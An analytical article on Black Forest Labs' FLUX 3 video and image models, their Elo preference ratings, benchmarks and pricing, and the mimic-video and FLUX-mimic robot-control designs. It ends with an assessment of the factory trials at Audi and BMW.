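Black Forest Labs tests the quality of FLUX 3's output by asking people which of two models' outputs they prefer. Two outside organisations collect similar votes on the released models. Their results are about as favourable to FLUX 3 as the company's for generating from text, but somewhat less favourable for animating an existing image.

### What FLUX 3 Video does

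The August version makes clips of 5 to 20 seconds, in formats from widescreen to vertical phone video, and adds sound unless the user turns it off. Users can start from text, an image or keyframes. A single clip can cut between scenes and camera angles. Characters speak with matching lip movements in more than 14 languages, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*.

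Users can also supply up to four seconds of existing video with its sound and describe what should happen next. Black Forest Labs says the model continues the movement, camera work and dialogue from the clip. If a character left the picture before those four seconds, the clip doesn't show what she looked like, so the prompt would have to describe her again.

Black Forest Labs also promotes the model for documentaries and short educational clips. It says a prompt of a few words can be enough, because the model combines knowledge from pretraining with "real-time grounding". This probably means the system looks up current information before generating. A correct fact in such a clip may therefore come from a search rather than from what the network learned by predicting video.

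Draft mode produces a quick, cheap preview. If the user likes it, the system renders it at full quality with the same subjects, composition and motion. Black Forest Labs' *What is FLUX 3?* gives prices from $0.17 per second for full renders and $0.06 for drafts, so a ten-second clip costs at least $1.70 as a full render or $0.60 as a draft. At these rates, trying five ideas as drafts and rendering the best one would cost $4.70, compared with $8.50 for five full renders. Draft mode costs more if the first attempt is good enough ($2.30 instead of $1.70), but saves money if the user needs two or more.

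### The July tests and what Elo means

For its July announcement, Black Forest Labs used FLUX 3 to turn text prompts into ten-second 720p clips with sound, and compared them with clips from eight other models. The share of comparisons in which people preferred FLUX 3 ranged from 93% against Luma Ray 3.2 to 52% against Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn percentages like these into points on a single scale. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the share of comparisons it should win is

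P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving this for the gap gives

D = 400 · log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

FLUX 3 won 60% of its comparisons with Kling v3 Pro, which corresponds to an Elo rating gap of about 70 points (400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4)). A model would be expected to win 50% of comparisons against an equally rated model and 91% against one rated 400 points lower.

| Compared with | FLUX 3 preferred | Equivalent Elo gap |
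| --- | --- | --- |
| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | 449 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | 210 |
| Grok Imagine Video | up to 69% | 139 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 60% | 70 |
| Happy Horse v1 | 59% | 63 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 57% | 49 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 14 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | 14 |

The conversion also predicts results between models that the test did not compare directly. FLUX 3 leads Seedance 2.0 by 14 points and Kling v3 Pro by 70, so Seedance should lead Kling by 56 and win about 58% of the time. This assumes that quality is a single quantity. If Kling were better at animation and Seedance at faces, the win rate would depend on the prompts.

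Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction, so each organisation chooses its own baseline, and a rating of 1,135 on one scale can't be compared with 1,135 on another.

Black Forest Labs called the July results preliminary and left out most of what a reader would need to judge them. The number of votes matters most for the two closest results. Distinguishing 52% from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 independent votes, while 60% takes only about 100. Votes from the same person, or on clips made from the same prompt, are not fully independent, so even more would be needed. Unless the company collected thousands of votes for each pair of models, it is fairer to describe FLUX 3 as level with Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash than as ahead of them.

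The choice of prompts also matters. A set with a lot of dialogue in different languages would suit FLUX 3, because Black Forest Labs considers languages one of the model's strengths. It would also help to know whether raters saw each model's first attempt or the best of several.

The video test results may also depend on the software around the model. Black Forest Labs said that both the model and this software were still in development. Such software can rewrite a short prompt into a detailed one before generation, as the company's API does for its small image model. If FLUX 3 had that help in the video test and some of its rivals did not, the results partly reflect the prompt rewriting as well as the models.

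### The August ratings

VentureBeat reported that Black Forest Labs had promised to publish its full methodology with the general release. The company published new ratings with that release on 4 August, but still did not say how many raters it used or how it chose the prompts. FLUX 3 led the text-to-video ratings with 1,135 points, based on tests that compared every model with every other. In image-to-video, it tied with Seedance 2.0 and beat the other models tested.

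The announcement also says that human raters preferred FLUX 3 for both tasks. That's hard to reconcile with a tie.

### What independent voters prefer

On Arena's website, visitors compare two anonymous clips and vote for the better one. According to a machine-written summary on the site 0dev, an updated FLUX 3 Video came second there for text-to-video in August, with 1,496 points, 16 behind Gemini Omni Flash. After 1,290 votes, Arena rated the Black Forest Labs entry fourth, at 1,494 points, give or take 17, so its true rank could be anywhere from first to seventh.

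These votes agree quite well with the company's own tests. ByteDance, which makes Seedance, had two entries, with 1,482 and 1,479 points. Based on these scores, people would be expected to choose FLUX 3 over either entry about 52% of the time, the same as the company's July figure for Seedance 2.0. Runway's only entry had 1,224 points and the better of Luma's two had 1,205, so the expected figures are 83% against Runway and 84% against Luma. The company had reported 77% and 93%, possibly for different versions of those models.

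Outside results are less favorable for image-to-video. The research company Artificial Analysis has evaluators it selects compare clips made from the same starting image, without telling them which model made each one. Its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranked FLUX 3 eighth in the autumn with 1,086 points, while Seedance 2.0 was seventh with 1,121. On 1 December, Arena (2026) ranked FLUX 3 Video twelfth with 1,451 and Seedance 2.0 seventh with 1,479.

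The percentages in the last two columns below show how often people should prefer FLUX 3 in image-to-video, calculated from these ratings with the Elo formula. The first column repeats the company's text-to-video results, so each row compares two different tasks.

| Compared with | Company, July, from text | Artificial Analysis, from an image | Arena, from an image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 60% | 62% | – |
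| Happy Horse 1.0 | 59% | 56% | 51% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 57% | 54% | – |
| Grok Imagine Video | up to 69% | – | 56% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | – | 48% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 45% | 46% |

The company's claim of a tie with Seedance 2.0 was therefore slightly generous. PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide from an AI video vendor, suggests treating models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a tool, since 45 viewers in 100 would still pick the FLUX 3 clip. But the gap is probably real, because the two models' 95% ranges on Artificial Analysis don't quite overlap, and a separate group of voters on Arena ranked them in the same order.

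The company's claim to have beaten every other leading model looks weaker. MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 are both more than 50 points ahead of FLUX 3 Video on Artificial Analysis, which dates them to July 2026, before FLUX 3 Video's general release. The company may have tested before those two models came out. On Arena, the original Gemini Omni Flash is also ahead of FLUX 3, though only by 15 points.

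Artificial Analysis ranks a newer version, FLUX 3 Max, second for image-to-video and lists its release date as October 2026. It scores 1,138 points, 52 more than the standard model, which is enough to win about 57% of comparisons between the two. The top seven models' scores are so close that FLUX 3 Max could rank anywhere from first to sixth.

### What a clip costs compared with its rivals

FLUX 3 looks cheap or expensive depending on the resolution. On Arena, its median clip cost $0.85, less than clips from ten of the eleven models ranked above it. The exception was the top-ranked model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which rated higher and cost less, at $0.70.

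The $0.85 is exactly what five seconds cost at the company's lowest rate, so most of the Arena votes were probably on five-second clips at 720p. Keeping a face or a room consistent is much easier for five seconds than for the 20 seconds Black Forest Labs advertises, so the ratings are weaker evidence about long clips.

FLUX 3 costs $17.40 per minute of 1080p video, according to Artificial Analysis. That is less than Seedance 2.0 ($22.45) but more than Wan 3.0 ($12.00) and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 ($9.12). FLUX 3 generates video at 720p and upscales it to 1080p, which costs customers about 70% more than the 720p version.

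FLUX 3 Max costs $2.55 per minute on the same list, apparently at 720p. That is a quarter of the standard model's lowest rate, although Max is rated higher. It may be an introductory price.

MiniMax H3 is the main competitor to FLUX 3 Dev, the open-weight version that Black Forest Labs promised in July. H3 already has open weights and is level with FLUX 3 Max in image-to-video. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks open models at text-to-video, H3 has 1,159 points, far ahead of the best version of the LTX family, which has 939. The only model between them is Pika H3 Flex, which seems from its name to be based on H3. An open model as good as the August version of FLUX 3 would probably still be among the best available to download.

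### FLUX 3 Image and Image Klein

FLUX 3 Image, released on 1 October, gives users more control over where things go. They can draw a bounding box, a rectangle on the canvas, and say what belongs inside it. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image*, users can also edit a finished picture one box at a time, and everything else will stay where it was. The model accepts up to ten reference images and produces pictures at up to 4K resolution.

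Local editing is hard because an image generator normally rebuilds the whole picture, and the autoencoder loses a little detail each time it compresses and restores one. A face on the far side of the room can change slightly when the user only wanted a different lamp, and after ten edits it may look like a different person. A program can avoid this by copying back the original pixels outside the edited box, but then the edges have to match, and a new lamp may need to cast light beyond the box.

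FLUX 3 Image Klein followed two weeks later. Black Forest Labs says this smaller model has the main abilities of the full one, including the boxes, the ten references and 4K output. Its generator has 5.6 billion parameters, which take up 11.2 GB at two bytes each, not counting the separate network that processes the prompt. A compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. It makes a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, a consumer card, and in about four seconds on the faster RTX 5090.

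In Black Forest Labs' own tests, Image Klein ranked first in text-to-image generation, editing and the use of several reference images. It is 38% smaller than the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein, but it scored 91 Elo points higher in text-to-image and 70 higher in editing. Those gaps imply that people would prefer its images about 63% of the time in text-to-image and 60% in editing.

Outside ratings from before the launch allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave FLUX.2 klein 9B 941 points, FLUX.2 [pro] 1,002, Krea 2 Large 1,026 and Qwen-Image 2.1, a 7-billion-parameter open model, 1,035. Adding the 91-point gap to FLUX.2 klein 9B's score would put Image Klein at 1,032, ahead of FLUX.2 [pro] and Krea 2 Large and nearly level with Qwen-Image 2.1. Image Klein's first place over Qwen-Image 2.1 in the company's ranking may therefore be closer to a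 tie. Gaps between models can vary with the prompts, so only direct votes on Image Klein could settle the order.

The speed comparison also slightly favours Image Klein. Black Forest Labs timed its own model on its servers, including queueing time, but timed the others from the user's end. The other models' times therefore include network time and the delay before a program checks whether the image is ready. These delays are probably short compared with Image Klein's 4.5 seconds, but they could matter when comparing it with a model of similar speed.

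### FLUX 3.1 Image

*FLUX 3.1 Image* came out on 3 December, and Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) calls it the fastest frontier image model in the world. Users can now paint over the area the model may change instead of drawing a box, and specify a colour by its code. The model has two modes, "fast" and "quality".

| Model and mode | New image | Edit | Price per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
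| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 4.5 s | 7.2 s | from $0.009 |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast | 2.7 s | 4.0 s | $0.015 |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, quality | 3.2 s | 4.5 s | $0.030 |

Figures are for one-megapixel images unless stated otherwise. The company advertises generating and editing in three seconds, which is about right for new images, but edits take longer. It also says a 16-megapixel image takes under 15 seconds, but its own chart shows 13.0 to 20.5 seconds at that size, depending on the mode and on whether the user is generating or editing.

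FLUX 3.1 Image costs little for a highly rated model, at $15 or $30 per thousand images. In the ranking from before FLUX 3 Image came out, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first and cost about $211 per thousand, but Meta's Muse Image was seventh and cost only $10.

Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3.1 Image ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party ratings and ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1. It does not give either FLUX model's rank. The charts in the announcement use ratings from Artificial Analysis, so the claim is probably based on those.

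The size of a 14-place improvement depends on where in the ranking it occurs. In the earlier text-to-image ranking, the model in 20th place had only 16 points more than the one in 34th, which predicts that people would prefer it 52% of the time. The model in sixth place had 95 points more than the one in 20th, which predicts a 63% preference. FLUX 3.1 Image now beats Nano Banana 2.1, whose predecessor, Nano Banana 2, was sixth with 1,124 points. If Nano Banana 2.1 has a similar rating, the improvement is probably closer to 95 points than to 16.

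The same claim implies that FLUX 3 Image ranks 15th at best, since it is 14 places below version 3.1. If FLUX 3.1 Image is around sixth, FLUX 3 Image is around 20th. That is hardly higher than the best FLUX.2 model in text-to-image, [flex], which was 22nd with 1,027 points before October, followed by [max] in 26th and [pro] in 40th. New competitors push older models down, so FLUX 3 Image may have started higher in October. Still, most of the progress since FLUX.2 that outside voters noticed may have come with 3.1.

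### Where the models may fail

There are few detailed hands-on reports of FLUX 3's failures. When FLUX 3 Image came out, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) predicted that independent tests would show how consistent its edits were once people could download the weights. The open weights released later were for the smaller Image Klein, so tests on them may not show FLUX 3 Image's weaknesses.

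The API for Image Klein includes "pixel restoration", which keeps the unedited parts of an image exactly as they were. This suggests that the model itself sometimes changes them. People who run the model at home may not have this feature, depending on their software.

For FLUX 3.1 Image, the company recommends the quality mode for lettering, fine detail and consistency across several references. The fast mode is presumably worse at these. An online shop that makes thousands of product pictures would want to know how often a label comes out wrong, which an Elo rating doesn't measure. Two models can have the same rating even if one always makes slightly dull pictures and the other makes beautiful ones that occasionally contain errors, such as a hand with six fingers.

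Votes on video can also miss errors in physics, such as a ball that drops a little too slowly.

### Competitive models and the case for joint training

These ratings show that a jointly trained model can compete with the best models. They cannot isolate the effect of joint training, because they compare finished products.

Image Klein's gain over FLUX.2 klein comes closest to a useful comparison, because the same company made both models and the newer one is smaller. But Image Klein came nine months later, when Black Forest Labs had better training methods and probably better training images, and either could account for much of the gain.

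Ratings have changed substantially within the FLUX 3 generation, whose models are all jointly trained. FLUX 3 Max gained 52 points over FLUX 3 in image-to-video within about three months, and FLUX 3.1 Image rose 14 places in two months. A similar gap between FLUX 3 and another company's model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of joint training.

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 shows that training on many media does not guarantee good pictures. Before FLUX 3 Image came out, the standard image version of Cosmos 3 was 53rd in the Artificial Analysis text-to-image ranking, with 986 points. Four of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 models ranked higher, and none of them generates video. NVIDIA designed Cosmos 3 largely for robots and simulation, so beautiful pictures may have been a low priority.

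FLUX 3 ranked fourth on Arena in text-to-video but twelfth in image-to-video. In image-to-video, every model starts from the same picture, so the votes should depend more on how things move. If joint training had made FLUX 3 unusually good at generating motion, it should have done better there than in text-to-video, where composition and style also count. However, the two rankings may come from different months, and voters may also mark a model down for changing a face from the opening picture, which has little to do with physics. FLUX 3 Max has since reached the top group in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, so the August model's lower ranking does not seem to reflect a limit of joint training itself.

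## How a video model is made to control a robot

A video generator outputs frames, but a robot needs positions for its arms and fingers, many times a second. *mimic-video*, a December 2025 paper by a team from mimic robotics, Microsoft and two universities, describes a way to get those positions from a video model. mimic later revised the design and replaced the video model with FLUX 3 to make FLUX-mimic.

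### The first version: mimic-video

The backbone of mimic-video is Cosmos-Predict2, NVIDIA's open video generator with two billion parameters. It receives five recent camera frames, a written instruction, and noisy data in place of the future frames. The action decoder, a network with about 500 million parameters, takes features from the backbone's 19th layer, along with the current positions of the robot's arms and hands. It uses flow matching to turn random noise into a block of movements.

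The team first fine-tunes the backbone on robot video, then freezes it and trains the decoder on demonstrations. During decoder training, the backbone receives the real future frames of each demonstration with a random amount of noise added, and the decoder learns to recover the recorded movements. On the robot there are no real future frames, so the backbone starts from pure noise. Developers can choose how much of that noise to remove before the decoder generates movements.

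In the robot simulator SIMPLER, the best single setting for all tasks was to remove no noise from the video, even though a cleaner video might be expected to give better movements. The average success rate with this setting was 46.9%. Choosing the amount of noise to remove separately for each task raised the rate to 56.3%, but that figure is inflated because the team tuned the setting on the same tasks it reported.

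*mimic-video* offers two explanations. First, the decoder learned from real future frames, and a fully generated video contains mistakes that real frames don't, so leaving some noise in hides the difference. Second, near the end of generation the network makes only small corrections to an almost finished video, and its features then contain less information about what is going to happen. A separate test with real future frames, which contain no generation mistakes, supports the second explanation. The decoder was most accurate with the video at about 40% noise and got much worse as the video became cleaner.

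The paper describes the decoder as a translator that turns a visual plan into movements. With pure noise, however, there is no particular plan to translate. If a robot could grasp a cup by the handle or the rim, the features at that point may represent both options, and the decoder has to produce a movement for just one. It can do this because it is also a generator, so different starting noise can lead to different movements. The iWAM paper argues that a single step from pure noise gives only an average of the possible futures. That is true of the video model's output, but mimic's decoder uses features from the middle of the network, where the options may still be distinct.

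### What the tests of mimic-video measured

For the main comparison, the team built its own VLA in the style of π0.5, with a three-billion-parameter image-and-text backbone and the same kind of decoder. mimic-video beat it in both simulators, by 46.9% to 35.4% in SIMPLER and by 93.9% to 85.9% in LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that had first trained on other robot data, beat both in LIBERO with 96.9%.

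The team also tested a pair of real robot arms with humanlike hands on two tasks, making 54 attempts at each. In one, the robot had to put a measuring tape into a box and the box onto a moving conveyor belt. In the other, it had to move a package to the belt. DiT-Block Policy, the third controller in the table, is a much smaller network trained for one task at a time.

| Controller | Cameras | Tape and box | Package |
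| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiT-Block Policy | One fixed | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| π0.5-style VLA | One fixed | 22.2% | 60.7% |
| DiT-Block Policy | Fixed and on the wrists | 42.6% | 74.1% |
| mimic-video | One fixed | 72.2% | 92.6% |

The π0.5-style model is a fair test of the backbone but a poor guide to how the real π0.5 would perform. It had none of π0.5's training on many kinds of robot, and developers usually fine-tune π0.5 with several cameras. The results suggest that video is a better starting point than images and text when everything else is equal, but they don't show which finished product is better.

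The claim of ten times better sample efficiency comes from the LIBERO benchmark. Its full training set has 50 demonstrations per task, and mimic-video matched the VLA's best result with 10% of those, about five per task. With one demonstration per task, mimic-video still succeeded 77% of the time.

These percentages count only the data for training the decoders. The team had already fine-tuned the video backbone on LIBERO footage, and the VLA's backbone had trained on the benchmark's recorded actions. The real robot's decoders also needed only about 1.5 to 2.25 hours of demonstrations per task, but the backbone had first trained on 200 hours of robot video. The approach therefore reduces the need for task-specific recordings with actions, which are more expensive to collect, but not for robot footage as a whole.

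"Twice the convergence speed" means that the decoder needs half as many weight updates to train. But according to the conference version of *mimic-video*, each update took 3.8 quadrillion calculations, compared with 55 trillion for the VLA, or about 69 times as many. Training mimic-video would therefore still use around 35 times as much computation. The team describes this as a deliberate trade of computation for data. That seems sensible for a factory, which can rent more processors but has to pay someone to guide the robot through each demonstration.

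mimic made a larger claim for the successor. According to Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026), the company said FLUX-mimic could learn some tasks from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more. That is a ratio of at least 60 to 1. The statement gives no success rates, and the ratio could be much smaller or larger depending on how often the robot has to succeed.

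mimic-video could process only one camera view. This is a serious limit for a robot with hands, since the hand often blocks the fixed camera at the moment it closes around an object. Adding wrist cameras nearly quadrupled the smaller policy's success rate on the tape task. mimic-video did better still without them, but it probably could have used the extra views.

### How FLUX-mimic produces a movement

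*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of FLUX-mimic. Most of the researchers work at mimic and the rest work at BMW. The table compares FLUX-mimic's design with the version of mimic-video that ran on the real robot.

| | mimic-video | FLUX-mimic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone | Cosmos-Predict2 | FLUX 3 |
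| Past frames used | 5 | 5 |
| Future video, at 5 frames per second | 56 frames (11.2 s) | 8 frames (1.6 s) |
| Backbone features used | From one layer | From every layer |
| Backbone while the decoder trains | Frozen | Also training |
| Block of actions, at 15 per second | 45 actions (3 s) | 20 actions (1.33 s) |

FLUX-mimic produces each block of actions as follows:

1. The backbone receives the five most recent frames, the written instruction, and noise in place of the next eight frames.
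2. It processes all of this once. Every layer produces features along the way.
3. The action expert, as this version calls its decoder, receives the robot's current state and random noise in place of the 20 actions. It has as many layers as the backbone, and each of its layers takes in the features from the backbone layer at the same depth.
4. The expert turns this noise into actions by flow matching, which takes several passes. The backbone's features stay the same throughout, so the backbone doesn't have to run again.

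Making the expert as deep as the backbone solves a problem with mimic-video. Its team had to find the best layer by trial, and success dropped sharply when the decoder used layers near the beginning or end of the network. The team wrote that the system should ideally learn which layer to use. In FLUX-mimic, the expert can use every layer, and it learns during training how much to use each one. One drawback is that the whole backbone has to run, whereas mimic-video could stop after layer 19.

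The robots in the paper have one fixed camera and one on each wrist. FLUX-mimic presumably uses all three views, although Chisari and colleagues do not explain how the backbone combines them.

A finished video would take many more passes through the backbone, but most of them would help the robot little because they settle details such as the texture of the foam and the reflections on a metal bracket. Where the parts and hands are likely to go already matters in the first pass, since the network has to estimate a velocity from the past frames and the instruction alone. The results from mimic-video suggest that the features from this pass are enough to choose a movement.

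Developers can still generate the whole video to inspect it. Black Forest Labs shows a predicted video next to a recording of what the robot then did. A match is encouraging, but the finished video shows only one possible future, and the robot's actions came from features computed before the model had narrowed its prediction to a single future.

### What the two parts of the loss teach

FLUX-mimic trains on the actions and the video of each demonstration together. The combined loss is

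L_policy = L_action + λ·L_video

with λ = 1 in every run. Both terms are ordinary flow-matching losses. L_action is the average squared error over all the numbers in the block of actions, and L_video is the same kind of average over the compressed future frames.

Both terms are averages, so the 20 short lists of numbers for the actions get the same weight as the thousands of numbers for the video. If the program added up all the errors instead, the actions would have little effect on the total.

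L_action trains the expert to reproduce what the person did in the demonstrations. It also changes the backbone so that its features become more useful for choosing movements. Used alone, L_action could damage what the backbone learned in pretraining, because a few hours of demonstrations are very similar to one another and the backbone could lose whatever does not help it match those movements.

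L_video works against this by making the backbone keep predicting what the cameras will record. It also provides information missing from the actions. When a robot pulls a foam part from a bin, its movement log contains the path of the hand, while the video also shows the foam bending and a second part coming out with it. When Chisari and colleagues left out L_video on one such task, the success rate fell from 100% to 65%, a larger drop than Fast-WAM had in a similar test.

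The training program draws the noise levels for video and actions independently and favours high ones. About 65% of the noisy actions are more than half noise. The distribution for video stays at its maximum up to pure noise, while the one in mimic-video falls to zero there. FLUX-mimic always runs its backbone on noise in place of the future video, so this change trains the expert more on the kind of features it will receive on the robot.

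### Frozen in July, fine-tuned in November

The July announcement and the November paper differ on how much the backbone has to change. In July, Black Forest Labs reported that FLUX-mimic outperformed earlier VLAs even with its backbone completely frozen, and did best when the backbone was trained along with the decoder. Air Street, an investor in the company, wrote more cautiously that the frozen version "remained competitive", while π0.5 with a frozen backbone never completed the task.

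Chisari and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone in all their experiments, at one-third of the expert's learning rate so that the pretrained weights would change more slowly. They report no results with a frozen backbone, which would have been a stricter test of FLUX 3's pretraining.

Even the frozen result calls for some caution because, according to the November paper, FLUX 3's pretraining included video from all of mimic's industrial recordings, including those of the tested tasks. If the July model had the same pretraining, its frozen backbone had already learned from footage of the task the robot was tested on. It would still be impressive that a decoder could use this knowledge, but less of the knowledge would have come from general video.

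The decoder may also have changed. The July post calls it "lightweight" and says it uses intermediate features, which would also describe mimic-video. By November it had as many layers as the backbone. Chisari and colleagues still call it compact, so its layers are probably much narrower than the backbone's.

### Moving while computing the next movement

A block of 20 actions at 15 per second covers 1.33 seconds. FLUX-mimic uses only the first eight, which take 0.53 seconds, and then replaces the other twelve with a new block based on newer camera images. This lets it correct mistakes sooner. The motors receive 30 or 100 commands per second, depending on the robot, so the software repeats actions or fills in positions between them.

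The simplest way to run such a system is to have the robot stop after eight actions and wait for the next block. With a delay of 101 milliseconds, the robot would stand still about a sixth of the time. These pauses also don't occur in the demonstrations, so the robot would keep getting into situations it wasn't trained for.

Computing the next block while the robot is still moving removes the pauses, but the new block may conflict with the old one. If the old block moves the hand over an obstacle and the new one moves it underneath, switching between them halfway would jerk the arm, and averaging them could send the hand into the obstacle.

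*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents a solution to this called real-time chunking ("chunk" is the usual word for a block of actions). The method treats the new block like a picture with a missing region. The actions the robot will carry out during the computation are already fixed, and the model fills in the rest to continue smoothly from them.

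In FLUX-mimic, this could work as follows. The robot is carrying out a block that began at step 0. At step 8, the system takes new images and starts computing a block for steps 8 to 27. The delay of 101 milliseconds is about one and a half steps, so the robot carries out steps 8 and 9 from the old block while it waits. The new block has to begin with those same two actions, so the expert generates only steps 10 to 27.

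Suppose a block contains H actions, a new computation begins every s steps, and the delay is d steps. The old block has H − s actions left when a computation begins, so the robot runs out of actions unless d ≤ H − s. For FLUX-mimic, the limit is 20 − 8 = 12 steps, or 0.8 seconds. Each computation should also finish before the next one starts, which lowers the practical limit to eight steps, or 0.53 seconds.

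The original method steers the model toward the fixed actions while it generates, which takes extra computation at every step. FLUX-mimic cites a later version, from *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), that handles the fixed actions during training instead. For each training example, the program picks a random delay, leaves that many actions at the start free of noise, and computes the loss only on the others. This teaches the model to continue from actions it cannot change. On two real tasks, making espresso and building cardboard boxes, the new version worked about as well as the old one and cut the average delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

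Physical Intelligence developed both versions for VLAs. They work with any controller that generates actions by flow matching, so the benefit isn't specific to video models, but they do make slow models more practical. In Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce the amount of work completed per minute by robots using real-time chunking, but it considerably slowed robots that had to stop and wait for the model.

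### What 101 milliseconds includes

mimic-video took 1.3 seconds to produce a block of actions on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and 470 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre chip. Black Forest Labs says FLUX-mimic's backbone can get from camera input to features in under 80 milliseconds on a single RTX 5090, the consumer card that succeeded the 4090. The whole system reacts in 101 milliseconds, which leaves a little over 20 for the action expert and for communication between the cameras, the computer and the motors. The paper from November gives no timings.

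A newer graphics card cannot explain most of this improvement. mimic optimised the software, and the backbone now processes 13 frames per camera, down from 61 in mimic-video. If the July version had the same 13-frame horizon, that alone would have saved a lot of computation.

FLUX-mimic is now about as fast as some VLAs. Physical Intelligence measured 108 milliseconds for a three-billion-parameter model that controlled a stationary robot over a network. But VLAs can be much faster. In *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX Pi0.5/GR00T N1.6/1.7*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, an independent developer reports running π0.5 in 17.58 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, roughly a quarter of the time FLUX-mimic's backbone takes on the same card.

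Black Forest Labs compares the backbone's 80 milliseconds with human visual reaction time, roughly a quarter of a second, but a robot's reaction time also includes the wait for the next image. With the settings in the November paper, the system starts a new computation every 0.53 seconds. If a part slips just after one begins, the robot responds about 0.63 seconds later. For slips at random moments, it responds after about 0.37 seconds on average. The system at Audi may start computations more often, since 101 milliseconds would allow several times as many.

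### Why better features could mean a faster robot

A graphics card can spread the work within a network layer over thousands of small processors, but it has to run the layers one after another, because each needs the output of the one before. Black Forest Labs says the number of layers therefore largely determines the delay. If a backbone had 40 equal layers and took 80 milliseconds, removing ten would save about 20 milliseconds. The saving could be larger in FLUX-mimic, because the action expert has the same number of layers as the backbone and runs several times for each block.

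Removing layers normally makes a network worse, but the company argues that a shallower network trained with Self-Flow can do as well as a deeper one trained without it. The Self-Flow paper provides some support, since one of its models generated better images than a larger one trained with REPA.

The chart in the July post compares networks of different depths by CLIP score, which measures how well a generated image matches its prompt. A shallow network could score well and still lose information about contact or the exact position of a part. To test whether the argument holds for robots, mimic would need to train FLUX-mimic on backbones of several depths, with and without Self-Flow, and compare success rates on a task such as inserting a control unit. Neither company has published such a comparison or the number of layers in FLUX-mimic's backbone.

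## What the factory tests at Audi and BMW show

Audi and BMW have both worked with mimic on FLUX-mimic. Audi's public evidence consists of a few sentences from its Production Lab, with no numbers. BMW researchers wrote a study with mimic that reports the number of successes and failures for each task, although the robots worked in a test cell rather than on a production line.

### What Audi has said

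In Audi's main statement for the July launch, Christoph Schneider of the Production Lab said Audi "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic" and had seen the robots handle soft parts in ways that "would have been simply impossible with conventional robotics". Black Forest Labs lists the jobs as kitting (putting parts into a tray in a set arrangement), inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures, joining components, and handling seals and cables. According to a photo caption in All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production*, the work is part of car door assembly.

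Black Forest Labs says people still do these jobs by hand mostly because of cost, which is a weaker claim than "impossible." Audi builds many variants of each car, and reprogramming an ordinary robot cell for every variant is too expensive. If cost is the obstacle, a robot also has to do the job cheaply, counting the time people spend teaching it and stepping in when it fails.

mimic was at Audi before FLUX 3 existed. In February, RoboHorizon's *Audi Deploys AI-Powered Robotic Hands on Its Production Line* (2026) described a two-armed mimic robot that fitted sealing strips, having learned from workers who wore recording devices. Some of what Schneider had seen by July may therefore have involved an earlier model.

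Neither Audi nor mimic has published the number of robots, how long they ran, how many parts they handled per hour, how often a person stepped in, or whether any production line would stop if the robots did. Other companies have released at least some of these details. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Shows How Robots Will Work in Tomorrow’s Factories* (2026), an announcement from the British robot maker Humanoid, describes a six-week trial at Ford in Cologne with 97% reliability and a longest uninterrupted run of only one hour.

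Audi also gives figures for systems it relies on. In January 2026, it reported that about 100 robots in its Neckarsulm body shop ran on a new cloud platform. The plant makes several hundred car bodies a day over three shifts.

### From a test to a production line

"Deployed" can mean that a robot spent a week in a factory hall or that a production line depends on it. BMW's plans for AEON, a humanoid robot from Hexagon, show that there can be several stages between the two. According to the BMW Group, AEON went through a theoretical evaluation and laboratory tests before a first "test deployment" in Leipzig in December 2025. BMW planned a second test deployment for April 2026, followed by a pilot phase starting in the summer.

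Audi's Production Lab tests technologies at an early stage. In 2022 Audi said that the lab's staff test a technology in a hall near the Ingolstadt plant, run small pilot projects and try it in a real part of the plant before taking it into mass production. Henning Löser, who runs the lab, said the goal was 99.9% reliability. In another interview with Audi, he said that 999 of 1,000 attempts might fail. He also described a new assembly concept that Audi decided not to introduce after a cost analysis, although the lab had already developed it a long way. The lab's interest shows that Audi considers FLUX-mimic worth trying, but many of the technologies the lab tries never reach a production line.

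Some coverage of the launch went further than the companies had. The MarkLines headline *Mimic Robotics, Switzerland, unveils FLUX-mimic AI model used in manufacturing Audi vehicles* implies that customers are driving cars the robots helped to build. In *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests*, Salivio (2026) wrote that Audi had moved beyond evaluation, but also that Audi was using the work to assess which tasks it could automate. Stephan-Daniel Gravert, mimic's co-founder, was more careful, telling Robotics 24/7 that "we want to prove" FLUX-mimic can meet Audi's demands on real production lines, which suggests it had not yet done so.

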